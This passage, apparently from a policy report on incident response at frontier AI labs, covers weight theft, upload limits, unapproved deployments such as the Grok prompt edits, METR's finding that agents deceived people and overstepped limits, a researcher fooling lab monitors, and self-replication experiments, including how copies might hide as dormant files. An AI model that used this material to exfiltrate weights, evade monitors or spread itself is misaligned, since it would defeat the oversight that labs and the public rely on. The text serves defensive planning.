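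Even for thefts, false alarms are a serious objection. A lab that stopped its model at every alarm with a 0.5% chance of being true would be wrong 199 times out of 200. It would break even if the cost per stop stayed the same, because 200 stops cost $1 billion and the one justified stop saves $1 billion. But the cost of each stop would rise. Customers would leave after the third or fourth pointless interruption, and engineers would start to ignore the alarm or switch it off. If the cost of a stop, C, rose from $5 million to $50 million, the threshold would rise from 0.5% to 5%. O'Brien and colleagues add that in some industries a shutdown could itself kill people, and C should include that harm too.

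L is even harder to choose, because nobody knows what a leaked model would do in a stranger's hands. If L is $200 million, the threshold in the first example is 5%; if L is $200 billion, it is 0.005%. Somebody who thinks the loss could be human extinction will get a threshold near zero and conclude that the lab should stop at every alarm, including false alarms from faulty sensors. The lab also has to decide whose losses count. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and a lab that counted only a tenth of the total harm would set its threshold ten times as high.

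These objections are good reasons not to make an engineer use the formula during an emergency, and the engineer couldn't tell a 0.5% chance from a 5% chance anyway. But planners can still use it in advance to compare measures. Suspending one account might cost $10,000. Even if it averted only a tenth of a $2 billion loss, the threshold would be 0.005%, a hundredth of the threshold for stopping the model. A change in L moves both thresholds by the same proportion, so the threshold for the cheaper measure stays lower however large the loss turns out to be. Staff on shift should therefore be free to take cheap, reversible steps on weak evidence. Shutting down a model calls for more evidence and a decision by someone more senior, who has to be on duty.

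### Evidence and communications

Responders who wipe a machine to stop an agent may destroy the only record of what it did. The agencies recommend keeping the model's weights, the test environment, the logs and a record of actions that the lab's controls blocked, as far as investigators need them. The logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant. The suspect model is the least trustworthy source on what happened. According to the National Law Review's summary of the practices, people should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them.

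This is harder with AI systems than in an ordinary computer investigation. Participants at the NIST workshop noted that a model may respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened. Investigators then have to rely on what the lab recorded at the time. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on outside testing companies, proposes asking whether a tester could still work out months later which runs had used a faulty set-up. A lab should be able to answer the same question about its own tests, so it needs to record the version, the settings and who approved them.

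Keeping all records may mean keeping customers' private conversations, and MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw a tension between preserving such records and protecting the information in them. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to reconcile the two before an incident. A plan should specify who can suspend the routine deletion of logs, which logs the suspension covers and who may read them.

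Responders also need a way to talk to each other that doesn't run through the systems they are investigating. A thief who has taken over an administrator's account may be able to read the company's email and chat, and would then learn of the response as soon as it began. An agent with access to internal messages poses the same problem. Disconnecting the network may also cut responders off from their contact lists.

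The lab can fix these problems cheaply. It can give its responders separate phones and accounts, and print the list of numbers, which should include contacts for its cloud provider and the government. Responders should also agree on a way to confirm identities, because an order to shut down the main model could come from an impostor. The lab should keep a copy of the plan off its servers, since responders may have to disconnect them during an emergency.

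### Conditions for restarting

A shutdown creates immediate pressure to restart. Customers complain, researchers sit idle, and the evidence of danger may still be ambiguous. Writing down the conditions for restarting beforehand shifts the burden of proof from those who want to wait to those who want to restart, who then have to show that the conditions are met.

The agencies recommend rebuilding from copies the lab has verified, fixing the weaknesses the agent exploited and checking that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. The lab should also confirm that its new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions against them. Someone then has to document the decision and the remaining risk. If the incident occurred during training, the lab must take care that its repairs don't reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it better.

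Replaying the incident is a useful minimum test of a control, because a control that misses the old incident is clearly inadequate. But passing is weak evidence of safety, since an agent may take a different route next time, and it is weaker still if the model recognises its tests. In that case, the lab can't restore confidence in the model by running more tests of the kind it recognised. It would need other evidence, such as the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

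Gruetzemacher would remove the threat before lifting containment, and suggests restarting in a restricted "safe mode" until the checks are complete. O'Brien and colleagues set an extremely high bar for redeploying any model shown to be capable of causing a catastrophe, preferably with outside auditors involved, and accept that some models should never return. A plan should therefore specify who can decide whether a model returns, and an executive whose bonus depends on the model's sales is a poor choice.

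### Telling people outside the company

Under voluntary practices issued by NIST, the NSA and CISA, a lab should tell the organisations whose systems an agent compromised, including any it only passed through to reach its target, and give their responders a timeline and transcripts. It should also meet its legal reporting duties, then voluntarily share AI-specific details, including near-misses, with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want labs to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

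A formal report and a warning to other labs serve different purposes. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a 2026 presentation at the NIST workshop, describes reporting as formal notification to a designated authority, and information sharing as an ongoing exchange in several directions. A plan might reasonably give the two jobs to different people, because a lawyer checking every word of a report to the government will be slow to warn a competitor.

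TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* argues that the practices neglect outsiders. Its author is a co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, and recommends a good deal of monitoring that such companies sell, but the central observation is fair. The practices mainly address organisations that are training or testing agents. By the author's count, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four labs disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time.

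The complaint is less convincing on notification. The agencies devote a whole practice to affected parties and also ask labs to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. TechRadar's article cites the advice to notify victims. It also objects that the agencies tell labs to cancel only the passwords and permissions under their own control. But a lab can't cancel another company's passwords, though it can tell the victim exactly which ones the agent used.

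Timing is a bigger weakness. A lab can't notify anyone until it has noticed the incident, and victims may not notice either. SC Media's commentary reports that two of the organisations Anthropic contacted about its own incidents had detected nothing until the company told them. TechRadar's article states that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach and that Google took about four months to confirm one, while companies typically keep logs for 90 days. With that retention period, Australian logs from the day of the breach would have been six days from deletion, and those from Google's case would already have been deleted.

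The National Law Review's summary gives no deadline for notifying affected parties, so a lab should set one in its own plan. The lab could send a short warning within a day of suspecting a breach, ask the other organisation to keep its logs, and explain the details later. An early warning does little harm even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

TechRadar's article also criticises the exclusion of prompt injection, and the distinction seems unlikely to matter to the victim of an intrusion. General cybersecurity guidance still applies, but it needs updating for AI. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a two-part revision, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadline for either.

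### Emergencies that outgrow one company

A lab can suspend its own accounts and switch off its own machines, but it can't order a cloud provider in another country to do the same. Gruetzemacher expects restrictions to expand abruptly beyond one data centre, because an incident that has spread beyond a single site probably involves many agents or copies. A plan that assumes the lab can gradually call for more help may therefore be too slow.

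For accidents, Gruetzemacher favours automatic cut-offs, or circuit-breakers, that people can reset quickly once they have found the fault. If one fails, the system should disconnect by default. Against an AI system that actively resists control, he recommends a series of increasingly severe steps. Each needs approval from a higher level of authority and stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. He generally opposes automatic triggers for the most drastic steps, such as shutting down power, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

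This fits the stopping rule, in which a higher C requires stronger evidence. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to authorise a shutdown if hospitals, food suppliers and other essential services can cope without the affected systems. Better backups reduce C, so leaders can act earlier, on weaker evidence. Fallbacks that a lab arranges for its customers have the same effect on a smaller scale.

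No lab can prepare for a worst-case emergency alone. Somani and colleagues found no consistent approach to escalating risks in companies' published safety frameworks. They recommend that developers write clear escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. The division of duties between developers, deployers and users is also unsettled, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists it as an area for future work.

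A lab can still settle its own side of the arrangement. It can keep an up-to-date list of every data centre that runs its models, agree with each provider on who may order a disconnection, and find out which government office answers the phone at night. It should also decide when staff may call that office without first asking the chief executive.

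## Cases of leaked and stolen model weights

Companies have already lost control of model weights several times. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. It cited news reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. NovelAI, a smaller company, had a similar leak in 2022, and its attempts to get the files taken down are better documented.

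### NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu

NovelAI sells a service that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022 an intruder broke into its systems, and its software and image models were soon circulating on file-sharing networks. Strangers were posting links on public message boards, so the loss would have been hard for the company to miss.

NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, responded with copyright notices. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, lists one from 22 November in its *takedown-notices* archive. GitHub (2022) published another, dated 30 November, 55 days after the break-in. It concerned a page that linked to the leaked software and included some of the company's own code. This was the second time Anlatan had caught the same user distributing its model and code. According to its name, the page offered a version for computers with little graphics memory. Anlatan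 also listed 23 copies of the page, because GitHub requires a complaint to identify each one. GitHub gave page owners a chance to make changes before it disabled anything.

These notices could remove links to the leaked files, but not the copies on people's own computers. The obvious harm was commercial, since people could use for free what NovelAI was selling. NovelAI itself later published the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use.

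The weights of Meta's LLaMA language models leaked without a break-in. Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Every approved researcher could hold a full copy, so one careless or defiant person could leak them.

Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended its policy of sharing the model with researchers. It also sent takedown notices, including one against a GitHub project that helped people download the weights. File-sharing networks pass pieces of a file between users' computers, so there was no central copy to delete. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had published software that could run the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta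 asking how it had assessed the risks. In July, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

Critics had worried that the LLaMA leak would lead to more spam and phishing. Investigators can rarely trace a fraudulent email to a particular model, so it is hard to say how much of this harm the leak caused. Hobbyists and academics clearly benefited from having a good model to experiment with.

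In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Users noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. Mensch did not demand its removal, but suggested on the model's page that the poster might credit Mistral.

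Mistral's response was probably the best of the three. The company could not get the model back, but it quickly confirmed what the file was and where it had come from. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a file's origin. A company that gives each customer a different watermark can tell whose copy leaked, but the watermark does not stop anyone from using the model.

### What takedowns can do

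Copying is still hard to stop. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming agent, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code Leak* (2026). The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8000 times*. Futurism's *Rules For Thee* reports that Anthropic responded with a takedown request covering more than 8,000 copies and said that the leak exposed neither weights nor customer data. A frontier model's weights are much larger than source code, so they would probably spread more slowly at first.

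*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual images that people make of others without their consent, provides a rough measure of how often deletion fails. On one platform where people shared models for this purpose, 63.0% of the models had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available through other links. These were modified image models, not leaked ones. The figure also overstates how often deletion fails in general, because it leaves out models that deletion had eliminated.

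A lab should still send takedown notices in the first few hours, when few people have the file. Takedowns can also keep casual users away later. But people who want to misuse a frontier model are the most likely to look for another link, so a plan should not count on takedowns to reduce the most serious risks.

### Why the known cases are reassuring but shouldn't be

None of these leaks led to a catastrophe, but the models were far weaker than today's, and some were close to public release anyway. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, the image generator Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on 4chan before its release in August 2022, and users used it to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. Its developers were about to let everyone download the model, so the leak mostly made this abuse happen sooner. If a lab lost a model it considered too dangerous to release, the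 leak could enable harm that would not otherwise have happened.

The cases also became public because somebody posted the files. A foreign intelligence service that stole a frontier model would have a strong reason to keep the theft secret, since the lab might cut off its access if it found out. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

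No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model, and possibly none has. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that labs are safe, because the public record would look much the same if a state had stolen one.

### RAND's attack routes and five levels

RAND's 2024 study has greatly influenced current thinking about this danger. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These include out-of-date software, stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Another is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

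The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation was to succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic security. The scores are averages of these estimates, not measured success rates. Eight of the routes were probably out of reach for criminals and disgruntled employees but feasible for states. The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers and about the seriousness of the threat from insiders. They disagreed much more about what states can do, which is the question a frontier lab most needs answered.

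RAND turned this analysis into five security levels, defined by whom a lab could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Not specified |
| 2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate effort | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 4 |
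| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

Level 2 does not cover insiders. According to RAND, Level 5 was not achievable in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn Level 5 into requirements for AI data centres.

A lab can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. If an engineer has left a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, a thief can take that copy instead of the well-protected one. A lab that claims level 3 should therefore be able to say where every copy is. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought security was impossible unless the number fell to the low tens, and others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

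Labs disclose little about their security, and outsiders can rarely check what they do disclose. When Anthropic tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were between finishing level 2 and getting solidly to level 3, with perhaps some level 4 work at the most advanced. That guess is broadly consistent with the Financial Times report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3.

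### How long a theft takes

Weight files are enormous, which helps the defender because they take longer to steal. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes. If a lab limits outbound traffic to 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed, the same transfer takes just over nine days.

| Limit on outbound data | Time to send 1 terabyte | Sent after 15 minutes | Sent after 6 hours |
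|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 11% | All of it |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours 13 minutes | 1.1% | 27% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days 6 hours | 0.1% | 2.7% |

If the alert comes at 2 a.m. and nobody acts until 8 a.m., a thief copying at the fastest speed will have finished before dawn. At the slowest speed, the thief will have 27 gigabytes, which may reveal something about the model's design but is not enough to run it normally.

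The lab should do this calculation for the smallest copy worth stealing. The miqu file was a compressed version, and it still worked well. If compression reduces a terabyte to 250 gigabytes, the transfer time falls from nine days to about two days and eight hours. That is still longer than a night, but the transfer could finish over a long holiday weekend if nobody was monitoring the alarm.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that such limits might protect the weights even if an attacker completely controlled the servers that run the model. For this to work, the attacker must not be able to change the limit from those servers. At level 4, RAND asks for limits enforced in hardware. Rinberg, a researcher at Harvard, writes that Anthropic has adopted upload limits.

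Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that a lab can't set its limit on outgoing data below the amount its customers need. If customers receive 100 gigabytes of text a day, a thief who could use that whole allowance would need ten days to steal a terabyte. The title suggests compression as a remedy. If the lab compressed the text to a tenth of its size, it could cut the limit to 10 gigabytes a day, and the theft would take 100 days.

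A thief might also hide pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary answers to customers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) study how a lab could detect this by checking that the answers really came from the model. One of them works at Anthropic.

Some experts interviewed by RAND considered limits incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and seriously harm legitimate use. Limits don't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building. An insider may also have permission to raise the limit, or know of a copy on a network without one.

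Even a limit that works as intended only delays a theft. A patient thief using a tenth of a 10-megabit-per-second limit would need about 93 days to take a terabyte, but according to RAND, most advanced state-associated hacking groups go undiscovered for years. A limit is therefore most valuable to a lab that also has good monitoring and someone on duty who is authorized to cut the connection.

### What a thief could do with the weights

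Frontier models cost far less to run than to train, so the expense would not stop a criminal group, let alone a state, from using a stolen one. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. At that price, $1 million buys at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words.

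The most immediate danger is misuse. The thief can retrain the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and the lab can't see what anyone asks the stolen copy or block their access to it. The severity depends on what the model can do. If it is very good at finding flaws in software, the thief could immediately start looking for ways into the computer systems of banks and hospitals.

A rival developer could learn from stolen weights, which can reveal some of the methods behind a model, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were a year behind would need nearly three times as much computing power for the same result, and a stolen model might help close part of that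 gap.

Rivals can also train on a model's answers without stealing its weights. According to the OECD summary, Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of extracting Claude's capabilities this way through large networks of accounts. Anthropic can at least close those accounts.

Finally, a thief can study the weights to find weaknesses that the lab's own service shares. The thief can test attacks on a private copy's safeguards millions of times without anyone noticing, then use the successful ones against the lab's service. The lab may have to change its safeguards even if nobody ever runs the stolen copy for customers.

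### How long a leaked model stays unusually dangerous

A leaked model remains dangerous for as long as copies exist, but eventually people can legally download an equally capable one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Someone who stole a leading closed model would therefore have roughly that long before others could download its equal.

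Suppose a thief steals a model two months before its release, and open models catch up four months after the release. The thief then has a six-month advantage over the general public. If the lab takes three months to discover the theft, half of that period will have passed before anyone starts to respond.

Four months is an average and may be misleading for the abilities that matter most. Open models could match a stolen one at writing and programming but remain far behind at designing pathogens, perhaps because their developers left the relevant data out of training. Companies that publish open models might also withhold a dangerous one, in which case open models would not catch up. A lab should therefore compare the stolen model with open ones on the abilities it is worried about.

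Protecting weights is worth the trouble even if everyone will have an equivalent model four months later, because defenders can use that time for work such as repairing software that the model could attack. The short lag also doesn't limit the harm from repeated theft, since a state that keeps its access can take each new model as the lab finishes it and would never fall behind.

### What a lab can do after the copying

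The lab first has to establish what it lost. Investigators can compare the amount of data that left with the size of the smallest useful copy. If 300 gigabytes left and a compressed copy takes up 250, the lab should assume that the thief has the model. If somebody posts a file, engineers can compare it with the original. A blackmailer may be bluffing about having the weights, so the lab should ask for proof. It shouldn't pay for their return, because the blackmailer can keep a copy. Often there will be no firm answer, so the plan should set a date after which everyone acts as if the theft succeeded.

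Meanwhile, the security team has to remove the thief's access. It should cancel the credentials the thief used and any others stored on the same machines, and look for other copies of the weights and any backdoors the thief left. The stolen model can't be recovered, but this work helps protect the next one, which is usually more valuable.

The lab should use its own safety tests to decide whom to warn. It should warn the people who maintain widely used software if the model is good at finding software flaws, and the companies that make DNA to order if the model gives useful help with biological weapons. Other labs need a warning too, because the thief may try the same route into their systems or use the stolen model to get past their safeguards. The warnings can leave out details that would help an attacker.

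Unlike a lab, a government can seize servers, question suspects and ask other countries for help. It may also know who the thief is. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified intelligence about threats with labs, which is much easier if some lab staff already have clearance. Wasil and colleagues want the US government to decide in advance which agency is responsible for what, so that a lab calling for help doesn't spend the first day being passed between offices.

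The lab's remaining task is to help defenders during the months before the stolen model becomes ordinary. It still has the model and the people who understand it best, and can lend both to defenders. It could run the model on important software to find the flaws that the thief would find, and help the maintainers fix them. People would also have to install the fixes. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The break-in there started with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years.

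## Cases of models deployed without authorisation

In the known leaks, companies lost their models to outsiders. People who were entitled to handle models have also put them into use without approval. The best-documented cases involve Microsoft, a business partner of OpenAI, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot.

### Bing in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, the companies agreed on capability levels at which a model must be reviewed before its first release or its use in other products. In 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft used an early version of the model in a test of its Bing search engine on users in India. The board had not approved the test.

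The Indian news site Madhyamam, summarising a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Some people at OpenAI therefore knew about the test, but they did not tell the company's directors. One director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

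*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, lists Altman's silence about India among the reasons the directors came to distrust him. He had also told them that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later found that it had approved only one.

Users may have noticed a problem before the directors did. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India had apparently encountered the chatbot's strange behaviour months before a New York Times columnist made it famous in February 2023. But Microsoft said in a statement quoted by Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models", so some of the complaints may concern older systems. When the unapproved test became public in 2024, Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then later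 confirmed that it had.

Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models that the safety board reviewed. This can be true even though the India test skipped the review, because the board may have approved the model after the test began. A lab that shares a model with a partner needs to approve each use separately and have a way to see when the partner starts a new one.

### Grok's instructions

The xAI cases involved changes to the system prompt of a model that the company had already released. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change and blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone.

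Three months later it happened again. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May, an employee added an instruction for Grok to give a set answer on a political subject. Grok then told people about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. It was posting these answers on the social network X, where users could easily see them.

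xAI explained itself the next day. Its statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), conceded that somebody had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. The company promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff responsible.

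Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change had caused this. After an unapproved change to a live system, a company often finds it hard to work out which bad answers came from the change and which the model would have given anyway.

Outsiders have only xAI's word for who did this and why, and blaming one employee is convenient for a company. But even by xAI's account, staff could ignore its review process, and the company had not fixed this after the February incident. A simple program would have helped by comparing the live prompt with the last approved version every minute and restoring the approved one if they differed. xAI would then have known about the May change at 3:16 a.m., before most of its users were awake.

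### Runs that a model starts itself

The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the most thorough assessment of whether agents could start unapproved runs inside a lab. Its findings appear in the *Progress Report* (2026) of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies use them.

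The assessors looked for "rogue deployments", meaning sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. They concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where their progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, which are the skills needed to hide a deployment.

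METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. An agent that leaves a process running is therefore more likely to be using it for an assignment than trying to escape. Responders would still have to stop the process, but they could expect less resistance than from an agent trying to escape.

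The companies' monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. To test them, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The researcher could plan in private, which was a large advantage. The monitors would have caught the scheme almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Today's models do their hardest thinking in written text that a lab can read, so an agent would find it very difficult to do the same.

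These findings are reassuring only for a lab that is actually looking. An agent that can't survive an investigation may still run for months if nobody starts one. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it did its assessment in early 2026. A lab should treat the reassuring half of the result as out of date until somebody repeats the work. (The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a different matter, because OpenAI had started those runs itself.)

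### Whether a model could spread

To keep running outside the lab, a model that had copied itself would need its weights, stolen or paid-for computing power to run them on, and some way to avoid removal.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests simplified versions of these skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. In one task, a model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

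The models did best at getting money and computing power. They struggled to install a copy on the new machines and to keep access to them. The institute considers current models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a model must complete four stages in sequence and has a 60% chance at each, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If it can keep trying without being stopped, it will succeed eventually. But each failure may leave traces, such as a rejected payment or a strange login. If defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each failed attempt and stopping the model for good, its overall chance of success is about 43%. If they notice half of the failures, it falls to 23%. Labs and cloud providers should therefore investigate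 clumsy failed attempts, even though these do no harm.

A more recent experiment by Palisade Research, a US group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined several stages. Models broke into computers, copied themselves onto them and used the copies to attack further machines, according to Euronews (Min, 2026). The Decoder reports that the best models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, and that one agent took about 50 minutes on average for each successful jump to a new machine. These success rates aren't comparable with the institute's because the tasks were different.

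Models available only through their developer's service, including the one that scored 81%, copied the weights of Qwen, an openly available model. They could not have copied their own weights, because they had no access to the files. The experiment therefore shows that a frontier model can spread a weaker model, but that it still cannot spread itself if its weights are kept secure.

The researchers also chose the target machines and knew that each had a flaw. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* concludes from interviews with outside experts that the study looks more like a preview of AI-powered hacking tools than of an AI escaping. That seems right, since the experiment measured whether models could spread, not whether they would try to. This is only limited reassurance for a lab, because a criminal could instruct a model to spread.

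### How much hardware a copy needs

Frontier models run on accelerators, which are chips that specialise in AI calculations and have their own fast memory. All of a model's weights normally have to fit in the combined memory of the accelerators running it. Labs rarely publish the size of their models, but a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, would fill 1,000 gigabytes at one byte (8 bits) per parameter. A common type of accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of this model would need at least 13 of them.

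| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | 80-gigabyte accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 gigabytes | At least 25 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 gigabytes | At least 13 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 gigabytes | At least 7 |
| 100 billion | 4 | 50 gigabytes | 1 |
| 8 billion | 4 | 4 gigabytes | None; a good laptop will do |

The requirement is somewhat higher in practice, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Accelerators usually come eight to a server, so the 8-bit copy would occupy two servers with a fast connection between them. Few homes or small offices have such equipment. A full-size copy would almost certainly have to run in a data centre, whose owner has customer records and electricity bills that could help trace it, and can cut its power.

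The hardware also limits how fast a model could multiply. If every copy made another one every 50 minutes, a single copy would become 1,024 in 8 hours and 20 minutes. At 13 accelerators each, those copies would need 13,312 accelerators. Even if a model could take over that many overnight, the owners would notice that their own work had stopped.

There are several ways around this. Compression to 4 bits nearly halves the number of accelerators, usually with some loss of quality, and newer accelerators have several times as much memory. A model can also run from a server's ordinary memory, though very slowly. Smaller models are the most important exception. A thousand copies of a model that fits on one accelerator would need only a thousand accelerators, which could be scattered among many owners. Such a model would be less capable than the best ones, but this year's small models can do things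 that only large ones could do a few years ago.

The calculation also covers only running copies. An inactive copy is a file, and a 1,000-gigabyte file fits on a cheap hard drive. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI system might leave dormant copies on many devices and start again once people relax their precautions. Searching the data centres would not find these copies.

A model that stays inside the lab doesn't need to find hardware elsewhere, because the weights and accelerators are already there. If a lab has 100,000 accelerators, an unapproved run on 13 of them uses 0.013%, far too little to show up in the electricity bill. An agent could also use a stolen customer account to send its requests through the lab's own service. Only a small program would then run elsewhere, and almost any computer can handle it. The lab can stop both kinds of run by itself if it can tell them apart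 from legitimate work.

### Finding and stopping unapproved runs

The lab needs an inventory of approved runs for this. Each entry should give the model's version, its instructions, the machines it uses, the person responsible and the date the run must end. Software can then compare the inventory with what is running and flag any mismatch. Mismatches should include approved runs that continue past their end date and approved models with altered instructions, as in the Grok case. The inventory should also cover uses by partners.

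Agents must not be able to edit the inventory, or a rogue agent could register its own run. In the first few weeks, nearly every mismatch will come from a researcher who forgot to register their work, and the lab will have to handle many false alarms before the list is accurate enough to serve as a trigger.

When an unapproved run has several copies, it is better for responders to cancel any credentials the copies share, such as passwords and digital keys, in one step. If responders stop the copies one at a time, those still running may be able to start replacements. A lab can make cancellation easier by issuing credentials that expire after an hour unless a separate system renews them. A forgotten run would then lose its access by default, but a fault in the renewal system would interrupt everyone's work.

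A lab needs help from cloud providers to find and shut down copies of its model running elsewhere. A provider can see that a new customer has rented two large servers and runs them day and night, but it can't tell that the customer is a model. The lab can recognise its own model but can't see what is running on the provider's machines. It could give providers a digital fingerprint of the weights to search for, though changing even one number in the file would defeat an exact match, and many providers promise not to inspect what customers store. It would be more practical for the provider to suspend an account at the lab's request, without waiting for proof, and work out the details afterwards. The lab and the provider would have to agree beforehand on who pays if the lab is wrong.

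Governments could help connect the two. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments improve information sharing between everyone involved, including the tracking of computing resources. They also caution that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough to contain an AI system. Unlike ordinary malware, an AI system could invent a new approach when its first one fails.

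### Options against a model that has spread worldwide

If all of this failed, a government might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. He doubts that any of the three would work.

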